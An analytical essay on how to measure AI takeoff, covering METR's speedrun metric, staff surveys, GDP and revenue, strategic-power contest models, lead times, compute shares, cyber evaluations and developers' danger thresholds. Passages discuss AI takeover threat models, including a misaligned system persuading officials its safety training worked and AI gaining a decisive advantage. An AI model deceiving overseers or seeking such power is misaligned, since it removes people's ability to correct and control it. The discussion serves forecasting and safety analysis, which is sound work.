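| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These numbers also show how the metric could produce a false jump. Comparing an agent with a cheaper human gives the same result as comparing a weaker agent with the original human. An agent that achieved 40% of Opus 4.8's speed-up at every budget would therefore have a horizon of $120 when the human cost is $2,500. Opus 4.8's speed-up would be 2.5 times that agent's, but its horizon would be more than 27 times as large.

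Near human level, the horizon can become undefined, because the curves don't cross if the agent's returns never fall below a human's. METR says that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. It suggests switching at that point to the cost of a 1% improvement, which is still meaningful when AI is better than people.

For now, a horizon of $3,300 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newer Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also covers only agents working alone, so it can't measure how much AI helps a human contestant.

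Anthropic's own optimisation test gives a very different impression. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model, and the average speedup rose from about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results probably differ mainly because Anthropic's starting code, as the company acknowledges, leaves a lot of room for improvement, while contestants had been refining the NanoGPT code for almost two years. Frontier research is probably more like the NanoGPT case, though agents could still speed it up by improving code that nobody has had time to optimise.

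The speedrun also provides evidence on whether research gets harder as it advances. The human labour needed for a 1% speed-up stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This puts β close to zero in Ord's growth equation, low enough for a labour explosion if the rest of AI research behaved the same way. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay so stable over a wider range.

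### Counting research results

Counting papers, proofs or improvements treats them as about equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues' work on algorithms suggests they are not, since two inventions accounted for most of a decade's measured gains at large scale. A laboratory could publish hundreds of sound results in a year and contribute less than the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The problem gets worse when output becomes easier to produce. Demirer and colleagues cite a finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

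Anthropic disagrees that rare ideas matter most. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, automating this routine work would speed up AI progress considerably, even if Claude never acquires good judgement. The two views may be partly compatible, because the Transformer's advantage grew as developers did the routine work of scaling it up. But they lead to different forecasts if progress soon requires another idea like the Transformer.

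Even clear research results can be less useful for building better models than they first appear. Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open safety problem of getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker supervisor. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

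Estimates of time saved can also mislead. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done it. Counting the fixes as four years of extra research would therefore overstate their value, because the company had evidently not considered them worth that much of an engineer's time.

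### Asking the researchers

The fourfold figure for output at Anthropic comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the problem of low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. Its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the gain turned out to be much larger than it now seems. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which, contrary to expectations, AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, though those tools were much weaker than today's.

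Surveys have also served as evidence that AI is safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher.

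In its May 2026 review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small in a later survey about Mythos Preview, in which four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample of staff, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 48%.

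METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In the example above, research goes 3.6 times faster while people still do a fifth of the original work, and a survey limited to whether AI can replace a researcher could miss this. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

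## Economic value

Economic value weights each ability by what people will pay for it, unlike a count of papers or code changes. It also has no fixed maximum, and estimates of world output go back ten thousand years. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, depends on that historical record.

AI takeoff could be measured in money using at least three quantities. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces. The revenue of AI companies is what customers pay them. The value of the tasks AI could perform is what people now earn for that work, whether or not anyone has deployed AI to do it.

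The three measures can differ greatly. Suppose an AI system learns to do work for which accountants earn $100 billion a year. The tasks it could perform are immediately worth $100 billion. If firms give the system a tenth of the work, and competition pushes the price down to 5% of the old wages, AI companies earn $0.5 billion. Output rises by about $9.5 billion if the displaced accountants find other work at the same pay, and doesn't rise if they stay unemployed.

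### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case against using economic output to date a takeoff or measure its speed. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and any surge in growth, but perhaps through different AI abilities and after different delays. Anyone who uses growth to date the point of no return therefore has to show that the abilities and delays roughly match. He compares extrapolating output to predict AI with extrapolating the world's temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

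He then gives reasons why the point of no return could come first. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. AI also has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace them on a large scale, while a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. Finally, growth requires new products, factories and robots, which take years to build, whereas power can be seized quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

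Some of his scenarios require much less than conquest. A misaligned system might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market, so it never appears in sales figures. AI-driven persuasion could make public debate too poor to handle the problem, or somebody could use AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be easier than raising world growth. Research could also outrun production, so that a more dangerous generation of inventions already exists by the time an earlier one has raised growth.

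Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

He objects to GDP as a measure of takeoff speed for a slightly different reason. He thinks people care about speed because a slow takeoff would bring small failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about risk, several competing projects, and a world already transformed by new technology. GDP growth may be only loosely related to these. In one of his scenarios, all five are present, but products take years to spread, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without passing through 30%. In another, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought.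 At $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, the system is far too expensive to replace many workers. It gains a decisive position quickly, while output grows gradually enough to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo accepts that danger could come before growth, after it, or at the same time, and he takes this as further evidence that output is a poor guide.

### Would growth give a warning?

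Kokotajlo reports in a later review of his own essay that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his position.

Christiano also objected to the colonial precedent, arguing that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year for centuries. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while common estimates of world growth over that period are closer to 50-fold. In the discussion, Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought.

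He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first. The same applies to sectors. If an AI industry makes up 1% of world output and grows by 50% in a year, it adds only half a percentage point to world growth. An analyst tracking the industry would notice the rapid growth years before one tracking world output.

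In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo addresses the objection that AI should add some growth before it can take over, because there are many more ways to be useful than to take over. He replies that speeding up growth might require automating around 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to make at least one route to disaster possible. He considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better measure than world output.

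Events since 2020 give each side some support. AI companies now sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of services a year, and no AI has taken over, so major commercial use did come first. But GDP didn't provide the early signal that revenue did. Sarma and colleagues found no sign of AI in aggregate economic statistics in early 2026, when AI could already do a good deal of professional programming.

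### How the accounts can hide a jump

Real GDP, the usual measure of growth, might not jump even if AI suddenly transformed production. It is meant to track quantities of goods rather than their prices, so economists must value every year's goods at the same set of prices. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) shows how much the choice of prices matters, using an example economy that makes only apples and brass.

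Suppose an economy produces three units each of apples and brass, both priced at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units, while the production and price of apples stay the same. Total output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

The table repeats the example's improvement twice more. The last column uses the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which is how the United States now calculates real GDP.

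| Year | Units of brass | Price of brass | Brass as share of spending | Growth at last year's prices | Growth at this year's prices | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $1 | 50% | | | |
| 1 | 15 | $0.10 | 33% | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | $0.01 | 20% | 133% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | $0.001 | 11% | 80% | 10% | 41% |

Brass production rises fivefold every year, but measured growth slows under all three methods because people spend a shrinking share of their money on brass. Over the whole period, output grows 63-fold at the original prices, 4.7-fold under the combined method and 12% at the final prices.

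Wentworth argues that the smoothness of past GDP growth is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. Real US output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, while he estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen roughly a trillionfold. After a jump in AI capability, GDP will be dominated by whatever AI has not made cheaper, even if that is only houses or old paintings.

Commenters under the LessWrong copy of Wentworth's essay raised two good objections. First, most rich countries no longer use a single base year. They recalculate the weights every year and chain the results together, as in the last column, so a sudden boom does appear while the good is still fairly expensive. Second, falling weights may be correct, because a price reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and the billionth transistor is less useful than the first thousand were. Over short periods,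 real GDP therefore tracks gains to consumers reasonably well.

Wentworth largely accepts the second point but replies that he isn't trying to measure consumer welfare. The distinction matters for takeoff because a capability doesn't become less dangerous as it gets cheaper. If AI made breaking into computers almost free, attackers and defenders might spend very little on it, and it would barely affect measured economic output.

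The brass example also assumes limited demand, since the price falls tenfold while sales rise only fivefold. If sales rose twentyfold, brass would take a growing share of spending and raise total growth. So far AI looks more like the second case, because spending on it has risen sharply while the price of any given ability has fallen.

Slow sectors limit growth even when output is measured perfectly. Total growth is the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending, so a sector that doubles every year adds 50 percentage points to growth if it takes half of all spending, but only two if it takes 2%. The preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies how these "weak links" hold back explosive growth. It finds that the main benefit of past automation came from handing tasks to machines that kept improving rapidly.

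### Delays, rules and prices

A sudden jump in AI ability can raise economic output gradually. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do work worth 10% of output, and firms adopt it evenly over ten years. Growth would rise from, say, 3% a year to about 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good decade.

A major new technology can reduce economic growth at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett quotes a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which says that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring. They may have initially reduced output and employment.

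Regulation can keep capable AI out of large parts of the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will block AI from transforming housing or medicine unless it is powerful enough to upend politics. The world could then have very strong AI tools without getting much richer. Yudkowsky has suggested that the barriers might hold until AI is powerful enough to get around them, as in Davidson's extreme case.

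Revenue reacts faster than output, but it is price multiplied by quantity, and either can change without any change in AI capability. If a company halves its prices and customers use 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise the quarter's growth from 47% to 52%, though some customers presumably used more because prices were lower.

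### What AI companies earn

Until October 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on run-rates, which project a company's current sales over a year, typically by multiplying the latest month's sales by 12 (Willison, 2026). Willison lists the run-rates Anthropic announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in April 2026 and over $47 billion in May. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives a run-rate of over $65 billion for July.

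Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, allows a check on these claims. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, while quarterly figures are usually unaudited. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and those for the last two quarters from the same outlet's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The last column applies a rule of thumb associated with the AI Futures Project, that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

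ECI points per year = 15 × log₁₀(growth factor per year)

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous period | The same growth over a full year | Implied ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | | | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold | 9.4-fold | 15 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9-fold | 11.9-fold | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | | | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4-fold | 36-fold | 23 |
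| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 10 |

The rule does well over whole years because the frontier has gained 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024, but this supports the rule less than it seems to. Anthropic was a small company taking customers from larger ones, which can raise its revenue without any change in the frontier. Its revenue also grew about as fast in 2024 as in later years, even though the frontier was moving more slowly in early 2024.

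The rule fails badly over single quarters. It implies that progress fell by more than half between spring and summer 2026, while METR was finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, competition from OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, and possibly the season, and expects growth to pick up again. Apart from the season, these explanations concern Anthropic's market position, which can worsen because AI in general is improving.

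Revenue grew less in the third quarter than in the second, both in percentage terms and in dollars ($5.4 billion against $6.8 billion), so the slowdown doesn't depend much on the choice of scale. But a few customers could change the trend by themselves. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue, and most customers pay by usage.

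Revenue is also hard to compare across companies because they record it differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20, an AI company can book $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost, or book only $80 as revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), written before Anthropic's prospectus became public, warns that the company uses the first method and that this inflates its revenue relative to companies that use the second. A chart that adds up revenue across the industry could also count the same dollar twice, once at the AI company and again at the cloud provider it pays.

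Profits and valuations are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation. Kokotajlo prefers market value, which has the advantage of reflecting expectations about the future. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its run-rate, so most of that valuation reflected expected future sales. It would change with investors' mood or interest rates even if AI stayed the same.

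AI adoption, as measured by surveys, has grown much more slowly than revenue. The share of firms reporting AI use on the same US Census question rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. A yes-or-no question counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has automated half its work, and the share can't exceed 100%. Most of the recent revenue growth seems to come from more intensive use. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

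### When AI can replace workers completely

Revenue can't keep rising tenfold for every 15 index points much longer in an economy of today's size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. Three more tenfold increases would bring it to $68 trillion, more than half of current world output, and would take three years if the index rose 15 points a year. Either revenue growth will slow while AI keeps improving, or world output will grow far faster than it ever has.

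How much AI raises output depends largely on whether people still have to work alongside it. In a standard growth model, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about 26%, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can do everything the workers did, doubling the machines doubles output, and the extra output can pay for more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind and find that making machines better substitutes for workers typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income.

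The last improvement before full substitution could therefore raise output much more than all the earlier ones, even if it is a small gain on a test of ability. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* describes a simple model in which wages fall as AI takes over more tasks, so people choose to work less and total production drops. Output recovers only once AI has replaced human labour entirely. This drop is only a possibility, because it depends on people being able to stop working and on AI not yet producing enough to make up for them.

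AI companies' revenue might not rise with output. If several companies sold human-level work, competition would push the price towards the cost of running their AI systems, and most of the gain would go to customers. A company with a clear lead might instead stop selling its best system and use it for its own research. Its revenue could then fall as its AI became more capable.

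## Strategic power

Strategic power is the ability to get one's way when others resist. A company that keeps its best AI system to itself may lose revenue but gain power. A government, an alliance, or an AI system that no longer obeys anyone could also hold this power.

Unlike most of the other metrics, power can't rise for everybody at once, because it depends on how a party compares with its opponents. If attackers become twice as good at breaking into computers and defenders become twice as good at stopping them, both have improved but neither has gained power. A party can also gain power without improving, if its rivals get weaker.

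### Decisive advantage and the point of no return

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The possibility of such an advantage is a large part of why takeoff speed matters in *Superintelligence*. If takeoff lasts a few days, one project will probably finish before the next one starts and could then shape the future alone, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A capability metric that ignores rivals can't distinguish between these outcomes.

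In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates AI takeover by the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That point can pass without anyone having a decisive advantage. In one example, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build their own, leaving too little time to persuade them of the danger. In another, many weak systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. A chart of the best system's abilities would show nothing unusual on that date.

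He would judge takeoff speed by what happens before the point of no return, because a research programme that takes ten years to pay off is useless if that point is five years away, even if AI takes another ten years to gain political control. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay about GDP suggested also asking whether the most influential people foresaw each major AI ability a year in advance, and Kokotajlo liked the idea.

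Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually, and may already have started to. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of his post replies that the loss is in fact gradual and any single date is only an approximation. That date can depend heavily on the cutoff chosen. If people's ability to reduce the risk fell by 20% a year, half of it would be gone after about three years and nine tenths after about ten.

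### How a small lead can decide a contest

Economists who study conflict often use a contest function. If two parties have strengths *a* and *b*, the first party's chance of winning is

p = a^m/(a^m + b^m)

where *m* is how strongly the result depends on strength. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at m = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model used for chess. Doubling both strengths changes nothing. The values below are illustrative.

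| Strength relative to rival | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 75% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% | 99.9999% |

Suppose a party's relative strength rises steadily from 0.8 to 1.25 over two years. At m = 1, its chance of winning rises from 44% to 56%, which few people would call a change of regime. At m = 20, it rises from 1% to 99%.

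*m* can be high even if no single fight is decisive. Suppose two parties hold five bases each, the stronger one wins each fight 60% of the time, and the loser of each fight gives the winner one base. The stronger party then has an 88% chance of ending up with all ten bases, which matches the formula's value for a 1.5-fold advantage at *m* = 5. If captured bases also made the winner stronger, the chance would be higher. Kokotajlo similarly argues that conquest can start from a small advantage and scale up. He doubts that rivalry between misaligned AI systems would protect people, because the European empires were also fighting each other during their conquests.

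Nobody has measured *m* for conflicts involving advanced AI. Its value also depends on the scale used for strength, since squaring both strengths and halving *m* leaves every prediction the same.

### From months to a ratio

AI developers usually compare themselves in months, while the contest function needs a ratio. If ability grows exponentially and both parties follow the same path, then

a/b = 2^(lead/doubling time)

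The table applies this to a lead of four months.

| Doubling time of ability | Leader's relative strength | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.12 | 53% | 64% |
| 12 months | 1.26 | 56% | 76% |
| 4 months | 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 2 months | 4 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 month | 16 | 94% | Over 99.99% |

If the doubling time is constant and the leader stays four months ahead, the ratio of its capability to its rival's stays the same. If growth speeds up, the same four-month lead produces a larger ratio, so a leader could gain a lot of power in a year without extending its lead in months. Ord lists this among the dangers of AI that improves itself. Such AI would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

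### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought examines a route to a decisive advantage that involves no fighting. When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots could do all work, growth might keep accelerating, because extra output could pay for more of them. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.) Its illustrative formula for output is

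Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so a bigger economy grows faster and its lead widens.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. For example, if a bloc starts with 51% and initially grows by 3% a year, its share under the formula would be only 58% after 30 years but 84% after 33. If it started with 49%, its share would fall instead.

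Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if it temporarily reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with a majority of world output would keep it.

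Forethought is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make for itself. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against the compute used per answer, and the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a system they pay to use. Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

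Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely be a US-led alliance extending today's export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A LessWrong commenter on the essay expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets, so human spies would have nobody to recruit. They think even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

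That condition may be hard to meet. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a country that expected to fall behind permanently would have a strong motive to intervene while it could. Data centres and power stations are also hard to hide. A company is in a weaker position than a country because its own government can seize its computers.

A company would also need time to build factories. Forethought imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else, it would have to double its capital every month (2⁹ = 512). Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate, overtaking would take almost nine years even if the rest of the world added no capital. In a later note, Forethought called the company's success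 more plausible, because the relevant AI would be much stronger, having already rapidly improved its own software.

A country with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent, even if other countries would eventually have copied its technology. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead might claim most of the rest before the others caught up. Its share of world output might not change much at the moment when they lose their chance to catch up.

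### Why there is no accepted measurement

Nobody can estimate strategic power the way chess ratings estimate skill, from the results of many games, because contests over world domination don't repeat. Governments and companies also hide what they can do, and sometimes exaggerate it. There may not even be a single ranking, since a company might be able to break into a government's computers while the government can arrest the company's staff. Analysts therefore use proxies, mainly lead time, share of computing power and skill at cyberattacks.

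### Lead time

The best public estimates of lead time compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap on the index was 8 points, or about six months of progress at 15 points a year. By the rule of thumb that five points double the time horizon, the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open models could.

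A four-month lag suggests that a leader can't keep an ability to itself for long, which counts against a sudden and lasting shift in power. But the true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that the leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. Someone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, so they could match a company's best system of four months ago without matching its total AI labour.

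The lag also depends on the ability tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, trailed the frontier by four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long attacks. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps by closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026.

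### Share of computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In Epoch AI's earlier data on large clusters of AI chips, the two countries' shares were about 75% and 15% in May 2025. Comparing countries by these shares amounts to using the contest function with m = 1 and chips as the only source of strength.

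The Chinese figure is especially uncertain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little is public. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Even if the estimate for the other two thirds is right, the smuggling range puts the total anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million. The smuggling estimate also excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice US rules generally allow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of chips from China's Huawei may not match their real performance.

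Even a perfect count of AI chips wouldn't show who controls them. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. The developer renting the chips normally decides what to run on them, but in a crisis the owner or the government of the country where the chips are located could take over. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so a country's share can overstate what its best laboratory could do.

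### Skill at cyberattacks

Cyber tests measure something closer to power itself, because the model has to overcome a target's security. In one AISI test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts won't help with a step the model can never complete.

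The simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, so a high score measures skill at attacking an opponent that doesn't respond. Real defenders can use AI too, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for them to prepare. Whether they benefit depends on how quickly they act. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them. If Firefox's developers delivered fixes faster, the same model would give attackers less power.

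Cyber scores are also weak evidence of ability in persuasion, military planning or industrial production, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Kokotajlo thinks all the strategically important skills might be closely related and arrive together. If so, cyber skill would be a reasonable guide to the rest. Developers set their own cyber thresholds to determine when a system needs stronger safeguards, and these thresholds don't measure who would win a conflict.

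## Danger thresholds on a continuous scale

A danger threshold is an ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are required. AI ability rises more or less continuously, but a rule has to take effect at a specific point. A company that promises to tighten its security "as models improve" can always claim its current security is enough. If it ties the promise to a named ability, outsiders can at least ask whether a model has that ability and whether the company has acted.

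Some harms also have natural thresholds, because they require a complete chain of steps. Someone who can design a dangerous virus but can't produce or spread it can't start an epidemic. How much help people need from an AI to complete the chain depends on what they can already do. A team that can do every step but one needs only an AI that is good at that step, even if the AI couldn't complete the whole chain alone.

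### How developers define their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and one for AI research.

| Threshold | Who would use the AI | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
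| CB-2, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit |
| AI research | Anthropic itself | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

The CB-2 definition compares the AI's help with what a team could do using only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed reference year, the threshold would rise as AI improved, because each new model would add only a little to the help already available.

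None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic's early policy relied on tests chosen in advance, but in 2024 the company switched to requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, explaining that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change often. In its current policy, Anthropic accepts that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so staff have to weigh test results, expert opinion and experience with the model.

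OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

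Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its 2025 framework adds an alert threshold below each one, which is meant to warn the company if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

Results on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack show how much the choice of metric matters when causing harm requires completing every step. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished in six of ten.

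The table shows the same progress on two scales. The step counts for the Mythos versions are illustrative and are based on the assumption that their failed attempts got as far as Opus 4.6 did on average.

| System | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 21 | 30% |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | About 26 | 60% |

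Opus 4.6 already gets halfway through an attack when progress is measured in steps, but it looks harmless when only completed attacks are counted, and the danger then seems to begin with Mythos Preview. As with other multi-step tasks, counting steps gives an earlier warning, while the completion rate measures the harm more directly. Steps are therefore more useful for deciding when to start preparing defences, and completed attacks for deciding whether to release a model.

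The average number of steps completed can't replace the number of completed attacks as a measure. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, a system that averaged 16 steps would complete the attack about 22% of the time. A system that always got stuck after step 16 would have the same average and never finish. The second system might need to learn only one more skill to complete the attack, so analysts also need to know where attempts fail and why. Partial attacks can do damage too, since an intruder who never reaches the last step may already have stolen passwords.

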